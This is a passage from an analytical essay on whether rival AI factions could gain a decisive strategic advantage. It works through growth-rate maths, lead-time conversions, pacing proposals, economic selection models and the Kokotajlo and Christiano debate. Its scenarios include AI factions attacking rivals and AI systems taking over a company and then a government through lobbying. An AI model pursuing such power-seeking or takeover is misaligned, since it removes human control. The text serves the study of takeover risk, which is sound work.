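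Hanson assumed that intelligence consists of many specific skills and pieces of knowledge, which AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* summarises as a collection of "not-fully-general tools". On this view, no single project could invent them all, so specialists would each improve a part and sell it to the others. As technologies mature, developers also settle on common standards, which makes sharing easier. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build still better ones. Engelbart's group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 but lost most of its funding a few years later. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community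 of builders and users.

Hanson listed conditions that let the best competitor win by a wide margin, such as earlier wins that make later ones easier, or quality that depends on a few crucial choices. He also listed conditions that narrow the margin, such as leaks, shared standards and competitors' dependence on each other's inputs. Yudkowsky accepted every item on the list, but thought AI would have more of the conditions that widen the margin, mainly because an AI could use its output directly to improve itself.

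Yudkowsky cited an argument by Carl Shulman that whoever could run software copies of human brains 10 percent faster than anyone else would soon control the whole market. Hanson replied that being 10 percent better at one thing is rarely decisive, because competitors differ in many ways at once. Yudkowsky conceded the point for real markets, which he considered inefficient. He recalled a study in which factories differed fivefold in productivity and the worst took ten years to go out of business. Part of that delay may come from the habits of human customers and managers, so the delay might be shorter in an economy of AIs.

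Neither man foresaw how AI would develop. Yudkowsky dismissed neural networks, the technology behind today's models, and Hanson admired Cyc, a project to enter facts about the world by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom*, a LessWrong review of their predictions, gives Hanson a slight edge, partly because progress has needed far more computing power than Yudkowsky expected. But modern systems acquire most of their skills by training a fairly simple, general architecture on huge amounts of data, which doesn't fit Hanson's picture of separately built tools well.

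The review also argues that trading learned content has proved fairly easy. Developers reuse parts of one network in another, and they can sometimes merge two models by averaging their internal numbers. Several commenters disagreed. Averaging generally requires models that share a starting point and early training, and developers mostly train new systems without reusing old ones. A model can learn from the outputs of a model with a different design, but this transfers learned content only indirectly. Direct transfer is therefore easiest among descendants of one model, which would often belong to the same faction. Rivals have to rely on outputs, stolen files and published methods. This is a real handicap, but a much smaller one than the barrier Yudkowsky described.

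### Private and shared returns

A faction widens its lead only through returns it keeps to itself. A discovery that every faction uses leaves the ratio between them unchanged, however valuable it is, as in the toy model with full sharing.

The faction that owns a model keeps most of the gains from training it once and running many copies, and most of the lessons it learns from its own work. These advantages widen its lead until rivals steal the model or learn enough from its outputs. Any faction made up of copies of one model can also coordinate easily, so this ability gives the leader an edge over a coalition of rivals with different goals but not over a single rival of the same kind. Members of the coalition still have to bargain with and monitor each other unless they can merge their goals.

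All factions benefit from published ideas, from improvements to the tools and parts that specialists sell to everyone, and from cheaper chips if they all buy from the same suppliers. If most returns are shared in this way, the AI economy as a whole could grow hyperbolically without any faction gaining a runaway lead. Yudkowsky thought this would still go badly for humans, because AIs could all speed up together by trading improvements, while biological brains could use almost none of them.

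## How a lead of some months becomes a gap in capability

Two AI factions can grow in exactly the same way and still be unequal, because one of them started earlier. People usually state such a lead in months. If the leader is L months ahead and capability doubles every D months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

The exponent is the number of doublings that fit into the lead.

| Capability doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
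|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

For a lead of a given number of months, halving the time capability takes to double squares the ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's. This matters now because progress has recently sped up. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the evaluation organisation METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

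The formula needs a measure of capability that can meaningfully double, such as the amount of work of a given quality that a faction can do in a day. Test scores don't qualify, because a model that answers 80 percent of questions correctly isn't twice as capable as one that answers 40 percent.

### When growth speeds up

The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant over the length of the lead. Suppose instead that two factions follow identical hyperbolic curves, with p equal to 2, half a year apart. Each faction's size is then inversely proportional to the time left before its curve reaches infinity. When the leader has 1 year left, the follower has 1.5, so the leader is 1.5 times as large. When the leader has 0.1 years left, the follower has 0.6, so the leader is 6 times as large, although its lead is still half a year.

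Using the leader's current growth rate in the formula would give the wrong answer here. With a tenth of a year left, the leader is growing fast enough to double every 25 days, so 2^(L/D) comes to about 148 instead of the correct 6. The follower is where the leader was six months ago, and the leader grew much more slowly for most of those months. If both factions follow the same growth curve, whatever its shape, the ratio equals the factor by which the leader grew over the length of its lead.

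A sudden acceleration takes time to show up fully in the capability gap. If a leader six months ahead switches from doubling its capability yearly to doubling it monthly, and the follower makes the same switch six months later, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 1.4 at the start, 2.7 after one month, 9.5 after three and 64 after six.

### Looking back and looking ahead

"Six months behind" can mean two things. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower takes as long as the leader did to make the same progress.

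Suppose a leader doubles its capability every six months and is now four times as capable as its follower. Its backward-looking lead is 12 months, because it was at the follower's present level 12 months ago. If the follower doubles once a year, it will need 24 months to reach the leader's present level. If it can copy what the leader had to discover, and so doubles every two months, it will need only four. The leader will have advanced further by then, but the follower will have all the capabilities the leader has today, including any weapon or defence they make possible.

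Measured gaps between AI developers are mostly backward-looking, because an observer can only date what has already happened. They are also out of date. If a follower reaches in December the level that the leader reached in June, the backward-looking lag in December is six months, which is also June's forward-looking lag. December's forward-looking lag, the time the follower will take to reach the leader's December level, can't be measured until the follower gets there. The six-month figure overstates how much time the leader has if copying is getting easier, and understates it if the follower is running out of chips.

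The forward-looking lag matters more to a faction considering an attack, because it is how long the faction has before its rival catches up.

### The price of waiting

The conversion has a practical use in a November 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for a legal speed limit on using AI to build better AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve later models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei said it could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

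If every developer waits for the same length of time, their lags need not change. But if a leader stopped all progress for 60 to 90 days while a rival continued, it would lose a factor of 1.12 to 1.19 in capability relative to that rival if capability doubled yearly, and a factor of about four to eight if it doubled monthly.

The proposed wait would slow progress less than a full stop, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The later milestone is delayed more because slower research at each step also slows the steps after it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated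 that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Both estimates come from models built by the AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, so their agreement is weak evidence.

Suppose a leader starts six months ahead, then loses 126 days while its rival continues at full speed. If capability doubles every year, the leader's advantage falls from 1.4-fold to 1.1-fold, and if it doubles every month, the advantage falls from 64-fold to less than fourfold. These figures probably overstate the loss if the rival gets much of its knowledge from the leader, because the rival would then slow down too.

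The wait also slows research more as progress quickens. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) considers a similar rule under which AI research may use only models at least a certain number of months old. With a three-month rule, the newest models would be about 1.2 times as capable as those doing the research if capability doubled yearly, and eight times as capable if it doubled monthly. A rule that hardly slows research today could slow it a great deal later. Its supporters want this, but the greater slowdown would also give a developer more reason to break the rule.

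Amodei had argued two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that the United States would not have to lose its lead under coordinated pacing. Lifland doubts that a national slowdown would be long enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together.

An AI faction could face the same choice. It might want to check that its next model shares its goals before putting that model in charge of research. The faster capability doubles, the further each week of checking puts the faction behind a rival that skips the check.

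### Kokotajlo's argument from past wars

If short leads become so valuable, a gradual transition to advanced AI might still produce a single winner. Kokotajlo argued this in 2019, starting from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo argues that a 30-year lead has often been enough to conquer the world. A few of the newest warships could have sunk whole fleets of the previous generation, and a fighter plane's ammunition would have been the main limit on how many planes from 30 years earlier it could shoot down. Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have had about a 90 percent chance of defeating every other country combined. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a 3-year lead would be equivalent to a 30-year lead at the old pace, and if it becomes 100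 times faster, a lead of about 4 months would be.

A project would still have to get that far ahead. Kokotajlo imagined projects that each make discoveries and either publish them or keep them secret. The project with the most secrets has the most knowledge to work with, since it can also use everything its rivals publish. It can therefore stay ahead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined.

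The argument also depends on secrets lasting. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to become only slightly more common, because they depend on people and institutions that wouldn't speed up nearly as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. Britain failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought secrets were much harder to keep across a whole economy than within one AI project. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that some project would gain the ability to take over.

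One of Kokotajlo's illustrations is weaker than it looks. The leader begins a year ahead, and leaks cut the lead to six months, which he equates to 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months corresponds to only 5 to 50 years. The lead meets the 30-year standard only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

### The step he withdrew

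Kokotajlo later rejected the core of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough during such a transition, and that leads of this length are fairly common today. But he found a flaw in the claim that a project had a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for several years.

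He mistakenly treated a lead in secret ideas as a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 30 ideas that its follower lacks, and the follower gains 10 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If everyone starts finding ideas ten times as fast, the follower needs only 0.3 years to gain 30 ideas. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

The speed-up therefore doesn't help the leader by itself. It cuts the lead needed from 30 years to three, but it also cuts the leader's actual lead from three years to 0.3. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout the transition would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

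How much the lead shrinks depends on where new ideas come from. Kokotajlo compares projects that all keep everything secret to identical cars accelerating one after the other onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays the same number of seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally.

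In a calculation based on his model, the leader starts with 100 ideas and the follower with 50, and the leader's total doubles every year. If neither publishes and both totals double yearly, the follower has 5,000 ideas when the leader has 10,000, and is still one year behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas are public instead, the follower has about 9,920 at that point. The gap in ideas has widened from 50 to about 80, but the forward-looking lag has fallen from seven months to four days.

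Sharing narrows the gap far more here than in the earlier toy model of spillover, where it raised both factions' percentage growth rates. Here each public idea adds the same amount to both factions' totals, which is a larger percentage gain for the follower. A published list of useful techniques probably works this way, because the follower ends up with nearly the same list as the leader. A cheaper way to make chips may work more like the earlier model, because the faction with more money to spend on chips gains more from it.

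Kokotajlo thought a single winner could still emerge, probably even if the leading company did only 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. If that share stays constant in the calculation above, the follower ends up only about eleven days behind, so his guess seems to require the leader's share to rise. He also admitted he was confused, because his model makes lasting leads look difficult while history contains many rapid takeovers.

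Readers discussing the review raised two points in the leader's favor. If social processes such as spying speed up less than research does, secrets last longer relative to the pace of progress. Kokotajlo agreed that this makes a decisive lead more likely than in the past, but he was unsure whether it outweighs the automatic shrinkage. Another reader suggested that the leader's ability to dominate might depend on how many secret ideas it has rather than on its lead in time, and Kokotajlo thought a better model might work that way.

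### Christiano on countries and companies

Christiano did not draw Kokotajlo's conclusion from the prediction about a faster Industrial Revolution. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* argued that slightly weaker AI systems would transform the world before the most powerful ones arrived. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports, however, that he gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* reconstructs why he would not expect a single winner. The runners-up would have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they could fight back fairly well, and they would soon reach the leader's present level even if the leader was further ahead by then.

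This reasoning relies on a short forward-looking lag. Such a lag is reassuring if the leader needs years to turn an advantage into a victory, but less so if growth is so fast that a six-month lead is a 64-fold advantage and the leader can act within weeks.

Christiano also objected that a project that keeps its technology to itself gives up the income from selling it, and so can buy less computing power. Kokotajlo had pointed out that AI companies can go for years without a profit. But if the world economy doubled every year, a fund of fixed size would fall to an eighth of its original share of the economy in three years, and its owners could no longer afford to compete. Kokotajlo accepted much of this, but suggested that a government could avoid the problem by taxing the whole growing economy to pay for a secret project. Wei Dai suggested that a company could sell access to its AI without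 revealing how it works, as Google does with search. Distillation makes selling access less safe for a leader than it seemed in 2019.

Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as growth sped up, but he had doubts about smaller organisations. The 30-year estimate comes from countries that already had a large share of world output. A country with an eighth of world output needs to double three times, relative to everyone else, to equal the present total, while a project with a hundred-thousandth of it needs to double about 17 times.

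Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined AI systems that had already taken over a company and then took over the American government through better lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it. A faction that did this would acquire a large country's resources without having to double 17 times.

### What a ratio leaves open

One reader of the essay raised another objection to the example of Germany in 1939, that an army depends on the economy that supplies it. The reader argued that Germany had too little fuel and ammunition in reserve to conquer western Europe, and that the factories and refineries of 1910 could not have replaced what it used, so its tanks would have advanced quickly and then run out of petrol. Kokotajlo thought Germany could have captured enough industry or adapted within a year or two, but after hearing more about the missing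 supplies he conceded that the reader might be right.

An AI faction might have much better software than its rivals and still rely on chips, power stations and repair crews that those rivals control. Its lead would then be useful only while its stocks lasted, unless it could build its own supply before they ran out.

A leader can have several different advantages over the same rival. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the United States only a few months ahead of China in AI research but gives it nine times as much computing power. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one. Parrack estimates that this might make its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because some of the work can't be done in parallel. Running finished models is easier to scale, so nine times the computing power could support roughly nine times as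 many AI workers. If China stole the best American models, the research lead could disappear immediately, but the difference in computing power would remain.

None of these numbers gives the chance of winning. Suppose the odds of victory equal the ratio of capability raised to some power. If defence is easy and the power is ¼, a 64-fold advantage gives the leader odds of only 2.8 to 1, or a 74 percent chance. If small advantages are decisive and the power is 8, a 1.4-fold advantage gives odds of about 16 to 1, or 94 percent. Nobody knows which power would apply to a conflict between AI factions, and it could differ between cyberattacks, biological weapons and drones.

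Whether the stronger side wins also depends on what it wants to achieve. American forces in Afghanistan had far better weapons than the Taliban, but the war still ended in political defeat for the United States. Two rivals can also each have the means to destroy the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. A leading faction that cannot tell how strong its rivals are may not use a real advantage, because it could lose everything if an attack failed.

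## Whether factions that always want more outgrow those that can be satisfied

A faction that already has nearly everything it wants has little reason to invest its output in further growth. A rival that always wants more might therefore overtake it, even if the rival starts much smaller.

A goal is satiable (Bostrom's term is "resource-satiable") if a bounded amount of resources achieves nearly all of it. A faction that wanted only to preserve a record of every human language would need storage, power and some protection, but would gain almost nothing from a second solar system. A goal is insatiable if more resources always achieve substantially more of it, as with making as many copies of something as possible. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that people and governments usually get less and less from extra resources, so a state will rarely risk all its territory for a one-in-ten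 chance of ten times as much. An AI's goals need not have such diminishing returns.

A simple formula for a satiable faction's satisfaction is 1 − 1/c, where c is the amount of resources it spends on its goal. With ten units, the faction gets 90 percent of everything it could want, and with 100 units it gets 99 percent. For an insatiable faction whose satisfaction equals c, 100 units are ten times as good as ten.

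Patience is a separate trait from how much a faction wants. A faction could want very little but want it today, or want the whole galaxy but not mind waiting a million years for it.

### Selection by reinvestment

The simplest model of competition between savers and spenders gives each faction a growth rate of

g = s·A − δ

Here s is the reinvestment rate, A is yearly output per unit of resources, and δ (delta) is the share of resources that wears out each year. Suppose A is 0.5 and δ is 0.05. A faction that reinvests 90 percent of its output grows at a continuously compounded rate of 40 percent a year, and one that reinvests 60 percent grows at 25 percent.

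If they start equal, the saver holds 90 percent of their combined resources after about 15 years and 99 percent after about 31. The time it takes the saver to become R times as large as the spender is

ln R / (A·(s₁ − s₂))

Wear and tear drops out of this formula because it slows both factions equally. If output per unit of resources, A, is 5 instead of 0.5, as it might be in an economy of fast-working machines, the saver reaches 90 percent much sooner, in about a year and a half, and 99 percent in about three years.

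The saver would win even from far behind, so this isn't a runaway lead. If it started with 1 percent of the total and A were 0.5, it would draw level after 31 years and hold 99 percent after another 31.

By the time the spender's share has fallen to 10 percent, the spender is 39 times as large as it was at the start, and it has spent 40 percent of its output on its goals all along. If it cared only about its own consumption and nobody could take its property, it would have no reason to regret this. Its smaller share becomes a problem if the saver can use its size to seize the rest.

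The model also assumes that the spender always consumes the same share of its output, which is odd for a faction that can be satisfied. If the faction instead needs a fixed 0.2 units a year and starts with one unit of resources, it consumes 40 percent of its initial output, but that share falls as it grows. It ends up at 56 percent of the size of a rival that starts with the same resources and reinvests everything, and then grows at the same rate. A rival that kept consuming 10 percent of its output would fall behind the satiable faction after about 12 years.

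A fixed need therefore sets a faction back once, while a need that grows with income sets it back further every year. This holds only if the fixed need is small compared with what the faction starts with. If the need were 0.45 units a year, the faction in this example would never grow. Under increasing returns, even a one-time loss gets worse. If the two factions entered hyperbolic growth with p = 2 when one was 56 percent of the other's size, the larger faction's size would become infinite in the formula when the smaller had only slightly more than doubled.

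### What economists have proved about patience

Economists have studied the same question in markets, where people choose how much to save. In 1928 the British mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that if people differed in patience, the patient would end up owning everything and the impatient would live at subsistence level. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for households that cannot borrow against future wages. In the long-run steady state, the most patient households own all the capital.

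The interest rate determines which households save and which spend their capital. Suppose some households value consumption 3 percent less for each year they have to wait, and others 5 percent less. As long as capital earns more than 3 percent, the patient households keep saving, which pushes the return down. Once the return falls below 5 percent, the impatient households prefer to spend their capital.

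Newcomers can keep wealth from becoming completely concentrated. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin model an economy that new people with no wealth keep entering. Depending on the conditions, either the most patient people own everything or less patient people also keep some capital. A steady supply of new AI factions might have a similar effect, although existing factions would have reasons to keep new ones out.

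Becker's impatient households at least keep their wages. An AI faction's workers are all programs running on chips, so if it sells its chips or wears them out, it loses its workforce too. Impatience would therefore probably hurt a faction more than it hurts a household.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley, economists at Cornell University, extended the analysis to uncertain investments. Their 2007 paper, *Market Competition and Selection*, describes a theorem they published in 1992. If one trader saves at least as large a share of wealth as anyone else and divides those savings among assets according to the true probability that each will pay off, that trader eventually owns everything, whether or not the trader understands why this works. They also cite the economist Armen Alchian's observation that a race goes to the relatively fastest, "even if all the competitors loaf". Competition can select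 an insatiable faction only if one exists, because if every faction reinvests 60 percent, none gains on the others.

*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) replaces fixed saving rules with traders who plan ahead. It assumes complete markets, in which people can buy and sell a claim on every possible future event, and total resources that stay within fixed bounds. Under these assumptions, only patience and accurate beliefs determine who survives. Each trader gives up consumption in futures they think unlikely to get more in futures they think likely, so traders who are wrong about the odds end up with claims on events that rarely happen.

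*The Market Organism* (2006) combines a trader's patience and the accuracy of its beliefs in a survival index, ln β − I. The discount factor β measures patience. A trader with a β of 0.99 values next year's consumption at 99 percent of this year's. The term I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities. In the simplest case, any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes.

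Greater patience can make up for mistaken beliefs. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two assets pays off each year. A trader who knows the coin is fair and has a β of 0.96 scores −0.041. A trader who believes heads comes up 60 percent of the time but has a β of 0.99 scores −0.030 and wins. If both have the logarithmic preferences of Blume and Easley's example and start equally rich, the winner takes about 210 years to reach 90 percent of their combined wealth. A trader with a β of 0.99 who believed heads came up 70 percent of the time would score −0.097 and lose to the first trader.

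### When markets do not select for patience and accuracy

The theorem's assumptions don't fit rival AI factions very well. It assumes complete markets, in which everyone can make and enforce contracts about every possible event. Blume and Easley found that when markets are incomplete, traders with correct beliefs can be the ones who vanish. Overoptimistic buyers may push the price of an asset so high that a sensible trader consumes now instead of investing. That is the right choice at that price, but it leaves the optimists with the assets. Similarly, a faction that overestimated the return on chips might outbid a more careful rival for them. It would waste some of its output but could still end up with most of the world's computing power.

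Growth matters even more for satiable goals. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, show that when total resources grow without limit, survival also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Each doubling of consumption makes a further unit a quarter as valuable under the satiable formula 1 − 1/c, and half as valuable under logarithmic preferences. Suppose one trader has the satiable preferences and another has the logarithmic ones, both are equally patient and well-informed, and the logarithmic trader already owns nearly everything. The satiable trader's consumption then grows only half as fast as the economy. Its share halves about every 46 years if the economy grows by 3 percent a year, and about every three and a half years at 40 percent growth.

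The satiable trader falls behind by choice. It expects to be much richer later, when extra consumption will be worth almost nothing to it, so it consumes more and saves less now. Faster growth strengthens this motive. In a peaceful market, competition therefore favours those who always want more, even when everyone is equally patient.

Other papers also find that preferences matter, but differ on how general the results are. Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) derives a survival index that combines accurate beliefs, patience and aversion to risk. *Market Selection* (2009), by Kogan, Ross and colleagues, compares traders who have the same preferences but different beliefs. It finds that accurate beliefs win if total resources are bounded, or if relative risk aversion, which measures how steeply the value of extra consumption falls, has an upper limit. If relative risk aversion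 rises without limit as people get richer, even large disagreements may lead to only small differences in consumption, and people with bad forecasts can survive. Massari's *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2013) gives a counterexample to one of the 2006 paper's theorems, which covered traders who learn and who differ in patience. The coin example above doesn't rely on that theorem, because beliefs in it stay fixed.

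### Wanting more can mean risking too much

Insatiable goals can also lead to ruin. Suppose a faction can repeatedly bet any share of its resources at even odds and wins 60 percent of the time. If it wanted only to maximise its expected resources, it would bet everything each time, since this raises the expected total by 20 percent per round. But a single loss would then leave it with nothing, and its chance of surviving ten rounds would be only 0.6 percent.

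The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, chooses the bet that maximises the expected change in the logarithm of wealth, and therefore its long-run growth rate. In this example, the rule is to bet 20 percent of current resources, which gives long-run growth of about 2 percent per round. Betting half would shrink the faction by more than 3 percent per round in the long run, even though the odds are in its favour. Selection over many rounds therefore rewards a faction that behaves as though each doubling were equally valuable, whatever its actual goals.

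Short contests can end differently. If a thousand factions each start with one unit and bet everything on their own coin in every round, about six will survive ten rounds, with 1,024 units each. No follower of the Kelly rule could have more than 6.2 units by then. Another ten rounds would probably ruin all six, but one of them might already have used its size to end the contest.

Blume and Easley also argue that the share of wealth held by any fixed number of overconfident investors eventually shrinks to nothing. They were replying to economists who had claimed that such investors could thrive as a group through a lucky few. Their argument settles what happens in the long run, but it is less reassuring about a struggle between AI factions that a few large gambles might decide, such as an early attack or a bet on an untested chip design.

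Too little ambition is also risky. Blume and Easley describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms choose how much of their earnings to keep. A firm that maximises the expected value of its payments to its owners limits its reserves, so a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. A satiable faction that kept only what its goal required would be exposed in the same way. To be safe, it would have to hold far more than it meant to use.

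### Growing first and consuming later

That need for safety is the main reason to doubt that factions that can be satisfied would let others outgrow them. The same intermediate steps can be useful for very different goals, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence. A faction that wants only to preserve its archive of languages still needs to stop others from dismantling the archive for parts. If a rival reinvests 90 percent of its output, the faction can reinvest as much and put off work on the archive until the contest is over.

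In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) develops a similar idea about humans competing with AI systems that don't share their goals. He assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. If the assumption holds between AI factions, their shares of resources need not depend on what they ultimately want.

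Christiano lists several ways the assumption could fail. One is that some people care less than others about the distant future and so put less effort into influencing it. He expects this to give AI systems a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics, much as the fixed need did in the reinvestment model. Wei Dai objected in the discussion that humanity could still lose much of the universe's potential value through a one-time advantage. Christiano added there that the assumption could also fail if people handed their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seemed a good idea at the time.

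Wei Dai thought many of the failures had the same cause. An AI that respects its user's present wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, and people may be unable to understand a subtle strategy, let alone copy it. This is a serious problem for humans but probably a smaller one for a faction run entirely by capable AI, which has no slower user to consult. Any faction that replaces its old models with new ones still risks handing power to the wrong successor.

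Copying a strategy also takes time, since the satiable faction first has to notice how much its rival is reinvesting. In the reinvestment model, if the two start equal and the satiable faction takes a year to raise its rate from 60 to 90 percent, its rival ends up 1.16 times as large when A is 0.5 and 4.5 times as large when A is 5. A faction with something fragile to protect also cannot copy every move. If its archive needs clean air and a stable climate, it cannot match a rival willing to ruin both to build faster.

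A satiable faction can also trade away resources it does not need. Suppose it holds half of all resources but needs only a tenth of the total. It could give up the rest in return for a guarantee of that tenth, and an insatiable rival might accept to avoid a damaging fight. Both would get more of what they want than they could expect from fighting. The guarantee has to hold after the rival has become much stronger, and ensuring this is the central difficulty with bargains meant to prevent dominance.

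### Racing for unclaimed resources

Growing first is a temporary sacrifice only if the contest ends. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modeled the settlement of space, a race that goes on almost indefinitely. Colonists travel in "seeds" between "oases" such as stars, growing for a while at each oasis before launching more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever arrives first gets them.

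Those at the front must travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. If their numbers were growing from one oasis to the next, some of them could leave each oasis a little earlier, launch fewer seeds, still replace themselves, and pull ahead of the others. Colonists keep trading growth for speed in this way until the numbers at the front stop growing. Hanson concludes that each oasis at the leading edge launches many seeds, but on average only one survives to settle another oasis. The colonists put nearly everything they produce into the race.

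The result depends on colonists having varied or changeable values, being free to act on them, and expanding for long enough that the fastest strategy takes over. *Space races*, a paper on how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, notes that Hanson assumed short hops and therefore many generations. If settlers travel very far in a single trip, there are few generations and selection has much less time to work. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) adds that the outcome also depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. A single faction that controlled all the seeds could order them to stop and use what they found.

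Even if factions don't coordinate, racing to settle space need not use up all their resources. Once the frontier is far away, a settled star can add little to the race, so colonists who stayed behind could use it for other purposes without slowing their faction much. A satiable or otherwise high-minded faction could therefore race as hard as any other at the frontier and pursue its goals in the regions it had passed through.

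Patience also matters more than greed when factions expand through space. Territory that expands at a constant speed in every direction grows with the cube of time, so after t years its growth rate is 3/t. That is 3 percent a year after a century but only 0.3 percent after a thousand years. A faction that discounted the future by 1 percent a year would stop finding further expansion worthwhile after roughly 300 years, when growth fell below that rate, even if it could never be satisfied.

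Factions on Earth would be in Hanson's situation wherever resources went to whoever took them first. That might be true of building sites in lawless regions, or of orbits and asteroids. It is less true of chips, which come from a few factories whose owners choose their customers.

### Goals that cannot wait

Growing first works only if a faction can still achieve its goal afterwards. One of Wei Dai's doubts about Christiano's argument was that influence may not be enough when time is short. For example, a faction might want to save species that are dying out now. Its goal is satiable, because a few reserves and laboratories would achieve nearly all of it, but each year of delay means some species are lost for good.

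A faction that can be satisfied gains little by waiting. Suppose it achieves a fraction 1 − 1/c of its goal by spending c units. With 100 units, it could achieve 99 percent of its goal today. If it waited a year while growing at 40 percent a year, compounded continuously, it would have 149 units and could achieve 99.3 percent. It would therefore do better to act at once if the delay destroyed even half a percent of what it wanted to save. An insatiable faction whose satisfaction is proportional to its spending would gain 49 percent by waiting the same year, so it would accept a much greater loss.

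But the faction need not spend everything. Half of its resources would achieve 98 percent of the goal, and it could reinvest the other half. It would then be half the size of a rival that started out equal and reinvested everything. Under constant returns it would remain half the rival's size, but under increasing returns it would fall further behind each year. Delay therefore remains a partial answer for a time-sensitive faction only if its goal requires few resources compared with what it already owns.

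Trade holds up better, because an exchange can take place today. The faction could offer its rival control of the future in return for immediate help with saving species, and a patient, insatiable rival should value that offer highly. If the help arrived before the rival gained control, the faction would not have to trust the rival for long. The deal would give the faction nearly everything it wanted, but any other faction that had relied on it to help restrain the rival would lose an ally.

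## Simulated competition between rival blocs

Copying, shortages, learning from use and reinvestment would all act on rival AI factions at once. Sytsma's RAND model combines these forces for two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. It tracks only the gaps between the blocs, not how fast either grows.

In this model, a bloc has a decisive economic advantage if its lead over its rival causes that lead to grow, however small the lead is now. A bloc that is 5 percent richer than its rival can therefore have this advantage, while a bloc ten times as rich lacks it if the gap is closing.

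### Three gaps

The technology gap, x, compares how productive the two blocs' AI systems are. The deployment gap, z, compares how widely each bloc has put its AI to work, and the hardware gap, h, compares their capacity to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, 2.3 ten times and 4.6 a hundred times. Once any head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

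dx/dt = λx·x + β·(the smaller of z and h)

dz/dt = λz·z + ρ·x − τ·(z − h, if positive)

dh/dt = λh·h + μ·y

The three λ (lambda) terms give how each gap's size affects its own rate of change. A negative λ means that the follower's copying and investment shrink the gap. At −0.14, the logarithm halves in about five years. Sytsma lets only λx be positive, which happens when better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy. So λx is the net effect of feedback and catch-up, which the earlier toy model of spillover treated separately.

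The other terms link the gaps. A bloc learns at a rate β from the AI it runs, which is limited by its hardware. Better technology spreads faster through the leader's economy, at a rate ρ. If the leader's edge in deployment exceeds its edge in hardware, the τ term reduces the deployment edge. The income gap, y, widens the hardware gap at a rate μ as the richer bloc buys more hardware. When investment responds quickly, y is x + z, or x + h if hardware is the limit.

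These equations omit human workers because Sytsma assumes AI can do all their work. This makes the model easier to apply to AI factions than most models of national economies.

### Two ways to pull ahead without self-improving AI

If λx is positive, the technology gap widens by itself. If it is negative, the gaps can still widen by feeding each other.

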